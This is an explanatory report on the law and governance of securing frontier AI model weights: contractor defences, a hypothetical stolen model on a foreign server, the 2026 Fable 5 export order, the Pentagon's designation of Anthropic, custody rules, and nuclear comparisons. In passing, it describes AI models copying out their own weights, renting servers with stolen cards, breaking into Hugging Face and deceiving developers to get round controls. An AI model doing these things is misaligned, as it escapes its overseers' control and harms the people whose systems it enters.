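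The Court explained the limits of this protection on 25 February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, which FindLaw reprints. Former detainees had sued the operator of a private immigration detention centre for making them clean without pay and for offering them $1 a day for voluntary work. A lower court found no instruction in the government's contract to adopt these policies. The company wanted to appeal before trial, arguing that it shared the government's immunity. The Court ruled that *Yearsley* offers a defence rather than immunity, so the company couldn't appeal until the trial court's proceedings had ended.

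A custodian's defence under *Yearsley* would depend heavily on the exact wording of its instructions. If an agency lawfully ordered a contractor to wipe a particular server, and the contractor did only that, the defence could protect it from a claim by the server's owner. If the agency told it to "contain the incident" and the contractor chose to wipe the server, the defence would be much weaker. An order to break the law wouldn't protect the contractor, because the government must have had the authority to give it.

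Equipment suppliers have another defence. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose from the death of a Marine pilot who couldn't open the escape hatch of a crashed helicopter. The Supreme Court held that state law can't make a military supplier liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about but the government didn't.

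The maker of a shielded enclosure built to an agency's detailed drawings might have such a defence. A company that received only a general instruction to keep a model off the internet, and then designed the network itself, probably wouldn't. Neither example helps a private host with no government contract.

### A copy on a rented server abroad

Suppose an American developer keeps a model with an American cloud company. A contractor's employee steals the weights, and a month later a researcher notices the model answering questions on a server in another country. A local hosting company owns the server and has rented it to someone using a false name. The table shows what the developer and the cloud company can do by themselves and what they need others' help to do.

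| Aim | Alone | With a court | Only through governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect the original | Suspend accounts, replace keys and save logs | Order a known suspect to preserve evidence and stop using the weights | Arrest or search the suspect |
| Identify the renter | Ask the foreign host, and study any service open to the public | Obtain records from email and payment companies | Obtain records through police channels and search homes |
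| Stop the copy running | Ask the foreign host to suspend the renter | Obtain an injunction where the server is | Have police disconnect or seize the server |
| Remove other copies | Ask the people who hold them to delete them | Order known holders to surrender or delete them | Search for hidden copies, extradite the thief or use intelligence agencies |

The developer's best first step is probably to email the foreign host. The host has the same powers over its machines as any other host, and its terms very likely forbid stolen material. The developer should ask it to disconnect the server and preserve the disk, because the logs may show where the renter sent further copies. If the host refuses, the developer is still not legally allowed to log in to the server.

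A US court can help with anything inside the country, for example by ordering an American payment company to disclose who paid for the server. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) also reaches conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone did something in the United States to further the theft. A theft from an American data centre should meet the second condition. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that this provision applies to private lawsuits as well as prosecutions.

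A foreign host can usually ignore an American restraining order unless it has staff or property in the United States. Courts seldom enforce another country's temporary orders, so the model's developer would need to hire a lawyer and file a new case where the server is. English courts can order an innocent company to reveal a wrongdoer's identity, and EU countries must allow judges to order provisional measures against the use of stolen trade secrets. Elsewhere, the developer may have no comparable remedy.

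Police can do things that would be crimes for the developer. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned servers without first asking the owners. The warrant covered only servers in the United States. For a server abroad, US officials would normally ask that country's authorities to act.

Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask each other to preserve data quickly, but China and Russia aren't members. Obtaining the data takes longer. A White House review group reported in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The renter could send a copy of the model to a new server within hours. Governments also have sanctions, export controls and other orders, which a company can't issue itself.

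If the model had copied itself out and rented the server with a stolen credit card, the developer would have no more right to enter the machine than before. It might also have nobody to sue, since a model isn't a legal person and a DTSA seizure order requires someone who took the secret improperly or conspired to do so. The foreign host could still turn the server off.

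## How governments can direct, inspect and penalise a private custodian

In 2026 the US government twice used national-security powers against the AI developer Anthropic. One order took two of its models out of service worldwide within hours, and the other shut the company out of military supply chains. Neither order made anyone protect model weights better. The laws that mention weight security work much more slowly, and mostly require companies to write plans and report accidents.

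### The order that took Claude Fable 5 out of service

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department told the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

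The department had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for something that may not ordinarily require one. Such a letter binds the recipient immediately. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), written by lawyers for a customer that sued over the order. The company couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everybody.

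Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other is a regulation on items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics.

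The evidence seems to have come from Amazon, one of Anthropic's hosts. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. The government doesn't appear to have published that evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

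The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These penalties would make it very risky for a company with hundreds of millions of users to guess which of them were foreign.

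On 26 June a further letter allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had been unavailable for about 18 days, came back the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on how it releases future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, though Spencer Fane points out that the letter defines no criteria for doing so.

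#### An untested power

In the order, Commerce treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology for the first time. Also for the first time, it treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that authority.

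No court has ruled on this. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on the ground that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 Act would make another challenge harder because it exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A challenger would mainly be left to argue that officials broke the Constitution or went beyond the statute altogether.

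Internal checks are also limited. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval.

The order didn't bind Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose clouds also offered Fable 5, but Anthropic still controlled the service and could withdraw the model from them. It restored access on those clouds after restoring its own service. If customers had been running the weights on air-gapped computers in their own buildings, Anthropic couldn't have switched the model off, and the government would have had to find each customer and write to it separately.

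As a security measure, the order limited who could use the models and left the weights where they were. Read literally, it also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from both, including some who may have been helping to monitor or protect the models.

The loss of access also harmed bystanders. Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, note that businesses and government users in allied countries were cut off without warning or contractual remedy. In *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), they conclude that access to the best models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days.

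Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. After Fable 5, Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the scheme. A developer deciding whether to take part would reasonably hear that as a threat. The 1 August deadline for working out the scheme's details passed without a publicly confirmed framework.

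### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The other case began as a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. According to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), he suggested that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic.

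The formal power turned out to be narrower. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, Anthropic (2026) explains that Hegseth made separate designations under two statutes. The company had to challenge them in different courts and got opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk the statute covers | An "adversary" compromising a national-security system | "Any person" sabotaging a product, adding unwanted functions or otherwise manipulating it |
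| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | 25 September 2026: upheld by two judges to one |
| Position in mid-November | Under a permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic contests the ruling |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco wrote that merely invoking national security did not give officials "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

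The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence: Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and the company had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department argued that a refusal during a live operation could cost lives. The majority considered this enough, even without hostile intent on Anthropic's part. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required malice.

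Procedural rules gave Anthropic little protection. Section 4713 normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the government excludes it. The Pentagon skipped those steps, and the D.C. Circuit called this harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A supplier can petition that court within 60 days of notice (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Anthropic did so on 9 March, six days after Hegseth signed the designation. In April the court declined to pause the designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The court upheld the exclusion more than six months after the petition.

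The designation works through the military's contractors. A contracting officer can direct them in writing to remove Anthropic's products from work for the department, and according to Mondaq they have no duty to do so until then. A cloud company could therefore have to remove Claude from a military system while still hosting the same model for banks. Anthropic pays no fine but loses those sales, along with the business of any contractor that would rather not keep two sets of tools.

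The ruling also makes it riskier for a developer to keep control of a model once a customer has it. In the discussion of hosting contracts, Tillipman advised relying on technical controls because contract terms come too late. But the court counted Anthropic's influence over the model against it, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of nearly every developer. A company that wants military customers now has some reason to give up the means to stop them from misusing its model.

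### What the standing laws require

Most of the laws that deal directly with custody bind the developer, even when a host owns the machines.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
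| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published safety framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
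| US defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1513 | Military contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI | A security framework, which the Pentagon is to write into its contracts | Set by the contract | Contract remedies |

The EU AI Act imposes the broadest duty. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and Article 55 then requires the developer to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents data-centre space is therefore responsible for physical security it doesn't control, so it needs a contract that passes the duty on to the host.

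Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and test a model, through its ordinary interface or with deeper access, including to source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These steps involve written requests, with time to answer, and would be much slower than Lutnick's letter. For models that were on the European market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

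"Adequate" is a vague standard, but a voluntary code of practice partly defines it. Under the code, developers should protect weights at least against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is well below SL5. They should also report serious security breaches within five days, including any case of a model copying out its own weights.

California's law requires a developer to describe its security practices publicly and penalises it for not following them, but sets no minimum level of security, so a company that promises less runs less risk of a penalty. The bigger gap is in reporting. The law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer need not report the theft of a model that the thief has not used. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face either, so a duty to report that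 break-in would depend on a separate and more debatable category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls.

Section 1513 of the US defence act is unusual in naming companies that store or host AI. Once the Pentagon turns the section's framework into contract terms, those terms could bind a host directly. But the section applies only to companies with military work, and a custodian that finds the terms too expensive can decline the contract.

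President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. California does not require an outside auditor. But the accord has no penalties and isn't legally enforceable, and a signatory that disliked its auditor's findings could leave. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that lied to the public about keeping such promises. Amazon and Microsoft, which host other developers' models on a large scale, did not sign.

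Congress may replace some of the California and New York duties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would require independent verification of the largest developers and suspend state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. If it passed in that form, the state duties could lapse before either state had much experience enforcing them.

### Who can inspect a host in person

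No US agency has a general power to inspect how commercial data centres protect model weights. The Defense Department's security agency does review the sites of contractors that hold classified material, and assessors examine cloud services that want to sell to the government. In both cases the host agrees to inspection in exchange for business, and the inspection is meant to protect the government's information.

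Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that Congress renews for limited periods, comes closest to a compulsory power. It lets the president obtain information needed for the Act's purposes and inspect records, premises and property. The maximum penalty for refusing is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. President Biden relied on the Act in a 2023 order that required developers to report who held the weights of their most powerful models and how the weights were protected. The government sent no inspectors under the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

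EU law gives authorities stronger inspection powers over hosts than over developers. The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models don't include entering a building. But the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, covers cloud and data-centre companies, and national authorities can inspect the larger ones on site, including through random checks. These companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of turnover. An inspector could look at locks, access logs and staff procedures, but the directive has no specific standard for model weights, so a host might pass without anyone checking whether its technicians can read a model from a server's memory.

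Inspectors in any country would also have no agreed standard for judging how well a site guards model weights, because the SL5 standard is still a draft.

#### When the host is abroad

A state's officials generally can't exercise their powers in another country without its consent. The European Commission can fine an American developer that sells in Europe, but it can't send inspectors to a data centre in Texas. US officials have the same problem if an American developer keeps weights with a host in the Gulf. They can give orders to the developer, which can withdraw the keys or move the model, and they can ask the host's government for help.

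The United States also has leverage over foreign data centres because they want American chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a programme that lets approved foreign data centres buy advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants have to describe their physical and digital security and accept on-site reviews. A host that refuses a review can lose its supply, which is probably a greater threat to a growing data centre than a fine. This leverage weakens after delivery, since the chips keep working, and it doesn't apply to a host that buys its chips elsewhere.

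### RAND's four options

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They found that regimes work less well when any of four elements is weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. They then sketched four possible approaches to governing security at AI developers.

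| Approach | Basis | Verification | Sanction | Expected security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | New law and a new institute in the Commerce Department | Audits, in-person inspections, government break-in tests | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Government purchasing rules | Outside assessor, regular scans | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
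| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Outside assessor, regular scans | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Voluntary cooperation | None in common | None | Low |

The ratings in the last column are the researchers' judgement, based mostly on which companies each approach covers. A purchasing rule can't bind a company that doesn't sell to the government, and a voluntary club has to keep its demands low enough that companies will join. Only the first approach aims at the standard needed to protect models against foreign states, and it also costs the industry most. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one approach for all circumstances. They say the choice should depend on how dangerous one thinks the models will become, and on whether the market already gives companies enough reason to protect them.

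The United States now has something close to self-regulation, plus an emergency stop that RAND's scheme doesn't include. The GSA clause is a purchasing rule, but it protects government data and would need rewriting to protect model weights. The threat of sudden closure may encourage developers to cooperate with officials, but it does much less to show them what to build, because an is-informed letter contains no security standard that a company could meet in advance.

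Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's staff vetting and to its penetration testing, in which friendly specialists try to break in. This is part of the voluntary approach, but it would be useful in the other approaches too. A private company can't search intelligence files on its custodians. Government vetting would fill that gap, which fines and audits can't.

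All four approaches were drawn up for developers. For a hosted model, the duties would also have to apply directly to the host, and the institute or assessor would need a right to enter the host's premises. Otherwise the inspector could only visit the developer's offices and read the hosting contract.

### The constitutional objections

Any stronger American regime would face objections under the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether the amendment would allow the government to require official approval before a developer releases a model, or to classify AI research as secret. They think both policies are sound, so their doubts about secrecy deserve some attention.

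One objection is that a model is speech, because courts have sometimes protected computer code. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. An appeals panel sided with him on source code, which people write and read, but said it was expressing no view on object code, which only machines use. The court later withdrew the whole opinion for rehearing. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, but they overstate the precedent by reading it as a ruling that object code isn't protected expression.

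Even if weights did count as speech, the government could defend a rule against releasing weights that help people attack power stations by arguing that the rule targets what the weights do rather than any idea they express. A federal appeals court in New York relied on that distinction in 2001, when it upheld a ban on posting a program for unlocking DVDs even though it accepted that the program was speech.

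Another objection is that an approval requirement is a "prior restraint", meaning the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are most hostile to this kind of restriction. Mark and Scher think approval of releases could survive as an administrative licensing scheme with enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court required three such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship: a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and a burden of proof on the censor. The Fable 5 order offered none of these, so it would look weak under that test. But a court might defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did over the supply-chain designation.

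A power to keep research secret is harder to defend in court. If an agency could classify a researcher's findings and forbid their publication, a court would probably treat this as a classic prior restraint and strike it down unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear research in a similar way, and Mark and Scher regard it as a reasonable precedent, but the danger from a bomb design is easier to prove to a judge than the danger from a training technique.

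These objections mostly concern releasing models and ideas. A duty to secure weights doesn't restrict the speech of a developer who already wants to keep them secret, so it should be the kind of rule least vulnerable to them. The conflict arises when a developer wants to publish its weights. California avoided this by covering only unreleased weights.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, which raises the complaint that the state is forcing a company to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of another California law, which made social-media companies report on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation, was probably unconstitutional. SB 53 has a better chance of surviving a similar challenge, because a description of how a company guards its servers is more factual and less political, and because developers can remove details that would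 harm security.

Mark and Scher think administrative law is the larger obstacle. Courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Licensing frontier models would very likely be such a question, so an agency would need a new statute. It would then have to write rules through notice and public comment, which can easily take longer than the gap between two generations of models. Congress could shorten this by setting the main duties in the statute and leaving only the technical details to the agency.

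The Fourth Amendment limits inspections. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. The Court exempts closely regulated trades, but it said in 2015 that it had recognised only four, including liquor sales and mining. Data centres are unlikely to join them soon. However, an inspector can get this kind of warrant with a neutral plan for choosing which sites to visit, without evidence of a crime, and a judge can issue it without telling the host.

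## State custody compared with private custody

Warrants, fines and export orders leave a model in private hands. A government could instead take custody itself, as the United States has already done with an OpenAI model at Los Alamos. Several arrangements fall between a company guarding its own servers and a government agency guarding the model with its own staff.

| Arrangement | Staff work for | Site belongs to | Government's main lever | Example |
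| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-run | Government | Government, or a host it rents from | Direct orders | AISI's test systems |
| Government-owned, contractor-run | Contractor | Government | Management contract | Los Alamos |
| Private on government land | Company | Company building, public land | Lease | Data centres planned on Energy Department sites |
| Private under licence | Company | Company | Licence conditions and inspections | Plants that make fuel for naval reactors |
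| Private under contract alone | Company | Company or its host | Terms of sale | OpenAI's cloud service for the Pentagon |

The example of a licensed custodian comes from the nuclear industry because no American developer needs a licence to hold model weights. The arrangement on government land is new. Cowan recounts in *The Soldier's Servant* that President Biden opened federal land to AI data centres with an order in January 2025, and that President Trump replaced it six months later with one that dropped the clean-power conditions. The Energy Department then picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A company that builds there would hire its own staff and own its machines.

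The table runs roughly from most to least government control, but the details of a deal can change the order. A lease could require SL4 protection and surprise inspections, which would give the landlord more control than a weak licensing law gives a regulator.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the briefcases held the weights of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. In their public announcements, OpenAI and the laboratory do not mention the delivery or explain who holds the keys to the weights or what happened to the drives afterwards.

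By late August the model was running on a classified network on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined CPU-GPU processors. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists plutonium ageing among the subjects scientists would study with the model. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine. The Energy Department owns Los Alamos, but the people who run it work for Triad National Security, a company set up by two universities and the research organisation Battelle.

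OpenAI kept some influence over how the laboratories use o3. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI's announcement of the deal, describes a selective review of uses and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Both depend on people, because Venado has no internet connection and OpenAI can't monitor its use remotely. If a scientist at Livermore used the model in a way OpenAI objects to, the company would probably find out only if the laboratory or one of OpenAI's cleared researchers mentioned it.

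OpenAI insisted on more technical control in its 2026 deal with the Pentagon. Unlike Los Alamos, which has custody of its copy, the Pentagon can reach the model only through the cloud. OpenAI also sends cleared engineers to work with the Pentagon, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026).

State custody also had drawbacks for the laboratory. Vox reports that moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of scientific projects that were using it. That was a large part of the reason for ordering two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret work. The model also becomes outdated as OpenAI releases new ones, which by June 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol, and every replacement on an isolated machine requires another delivery.

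The three laboratories also have their own model, Chandler, which draws on data from all of them. Sandia Lab News (2025) reports that they needed a memorandum of understanding before they could share its weights. A different contractor runs each laboratory, so weights pass between companies even when they stay in state custody.

The Los Alamos deployment shows that a state laboratory can run a commercial model behind an air gap and that its scientists want to use it. It is weaker evidence that a state laboratory can keep a model secure. Nobody has reported a theft, but no outsider has published a test of the defences. A thief also had less to gain from o3, which was already on sale to the public, than from an unreleased model.

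### The comparison by function

| Function | Private company | State custodian | Likely advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat intelligence | Commercial reports, and whatever officials share | Classified warnings, including from spying on the attackers | State |
| Vetting | Court records, credit files and interviews | Police and intelligence files as well | State |
| Armed protection | Guards with few special powers, then the police | Armed guards with some powers of arrest, and troops in an emergency | State |
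| Technical talent | The people who built the model, at market pay | Government pay and slow hiring, less so where a contractor runs the site | Private |
| Speed | Can change a system the same day | Slow to buy and approve equipment, quick to issue an order | Private for daily work |
| Outside scrutiny | Auditors, reporters and courts, with few duties to disclose | Legislators, inspectors general and freedom-of-information requests, all limited by secrecy | Unclear |
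| Liability | Victims can sue, up to what the company can pay | Victims can sue only where the state allows it | Private, from a victim's point of view |
| Power to compel | Contracts and court orders | Warrants, seizures, sanctions and export controls | State |

The state is better than a company at most of the functions that protect model weights from a foreign spy service, but it can give a company several of those advantages while the weights stay where they are. Intelligence agencies can brief the company's security staff, and government investigators could vet its custodians if Congress allowed it. The FBI can already search a thief's house when the victim is a private company. A state custodian may need the same kind of help, because a government laboratory that holds weights doesn't run spies or issue warrants itself. It has to ask another agency, though it probably gets an answer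 sooner than a company would.

State and private custodians are open to scrutiny in different ways. The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies but not to companies. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used a lawsuit under the Act to show that the military wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI had no duty to give a reporter its own records of those dealings. However, the Act exempts properly classified information and trade secrets, which would cover much of what a state custodian does with a frontier model. A company's employees can talk about a dangerous model without risking prosecution for revealing state secrets, although they may break a confidentiality agreement.

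A developer has some legal recourse if its weights leak from a government site. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, so an agency that discloses one may owe compensation. A federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without authority also commits a crime. Third parties harmed by the leak would have a much harder time getting compensation, because the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes decisions involving policy judgement. A decision about how much to spend on guarding a model would very likely be excluded.

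### What nuclear custody shows

Private companies already guard material that could be used in a nuclear bomb. Two plants owned by BWX Technologies, in Virginia and Tennessee, make fuel for the US Navy's reactors from highly enriched uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses them and gives them a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers they must be able to defeat. The public version includes a violent assault by several well-trained teams with help from an insider, but the exact numbers and weapons are secret. Mock attackers test the guards.

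Licensed custody of AI models could work roughly this way, with one of RAND's security levels defining the threat. The company would pay for and run the defences, while the state would define the attacker and check the result. This is a demanding form of private custody, and it relies on an inspector, which doesn't exist for AI.

The NRC's reactor rules include an exception that would be awkward to copy for AI models. Under 10 CFR 50.13, a company applying to build or run a reactor doesn't have to design it to withstand attack by "an enemy of the United States", whether a government or a person. The rule dates from 1967, when an opponent of the Turkey Point reactors in Florida argued that the plant should be ready for an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule the next year. The reasoning was that the armed forces defend the country against other states and that a power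 company can't.

That division of labour works badly for model weights, although it makes sense for a missile, which everyone notices and which may start a war. The state attackers at SL4 and SL5 work in secret, and an army cannot stop a file transfer that nobody has detected. A licensing law for AI would have to require the company to defend itself against foreign states or assign that defence to a named agency, because otherwise neither would be responsible for it.

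State ownership hasn't guaranteed good security either. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and reached the building that stores much of the US stock of highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans and hammered on its walls. The government owned the site, one contractor ran it and another supplied the guards. The Energy Department's inspector general found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to the alarms. Some security cameras had been broken for months, and guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

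Federal officials on the site had known about the backlog of repairs. They told the inspector general that they no longer felt able to step in under the department's approach to supervising contractors. The department owned the building and could have ordered the repairs but didn't, which is why formal control is a poor guide to security.

Private nuclear plants have a bad history too. In 1965 a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Investigators never established how much had been lost in pipes and waste, or whether someone had taken the rest. Together with Y-12, this case gives little reason to think that either kind of owner is inherently reliable.

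The incidents most similar to the theft of model weights involved data, and two of them happened at Los Alamos. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information disappeared from a vault and were found weeks later behind a photocopier. In 2006, police who had come to a trailer on an unrelated matter found classified documents and memory sticks that a subcontractor's employee, who was scanning old papers for the laboratory, had taken home. Both incidents happened despite fences, security clearances and armed guards, though Los Alamos has since tightened its rules.

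### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Uranium is scarce, heavy and radioactive, and a plant can discover a loss by weighing its stock and comparing the result with its records, even if every alarm failed. The Apollo case shows that this accounting can be messy, but a custodian of model weights can't detect a theft this way at all, because the original file is still there after someone copies it. A thief can also make many more copies of a stolen model, which isn't possible with uranium.

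Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the AI office at Los Alamos, gave Vox a related reason for caution. In the early nuclear age, only a handful of people understood the science, and governments could tightly control the supply of uranium and plutonium. In AI, "everybody knows what's going on", and much of the work is open to anyone. A rival who fails to steal a model can often build something similar a year or so later, so delay is a more realistic aim for any custodian than permanent secrecy.

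Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

Uranium can sit in a vault for decades and still serve its purpose, but a model is useful to its owner only when it answers questions, so its storage must let queries in and answers out all day. Nuclear guards also have long experience of keeping people out but almost none of watching for a stored object that tries to get past its own controls, because uranium has no behaviour to confine.

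The comparison with nuclear material works better for chips than for weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59. Inspectors could count chips as they count fuel rods. That would help them find a large data centre that a thief or a state had built in secret, but it wouldn't show which model the chips were running.

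### The argument from state attackers

The main argument for state custody is that companies can't defend themselves against a foreign government alone. A company can buy good security, but it can't break into a foreign agency's network to learn what the agency is planning, and it can't threaten retaliation. Belfield thinks companies may need advice and support from their own state's security agencies at security levels SL4 and SL5.

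This is a convincing case for state involvement but a weaker one for handing over the weights, because the state can provide much of the help directly to the company. Some help can't be transferred because it depends on the site, such as military guards, government-grade encryption equipment and staff who already hold clearances. A contractor-run laboratory has all of these on the first day, while a private site might need years and a new law to get them.

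*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues for state possession as a way to avoid dependence on vendors rather than to prevent theft. A government that holds the weights can use the model on its own terms, and no vendor can withdraw it by changing a policy or going bankrupt. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why officials might want that. However, Grogan has open-weight models in mind, and those give the same independence to everyone else who downloads them.

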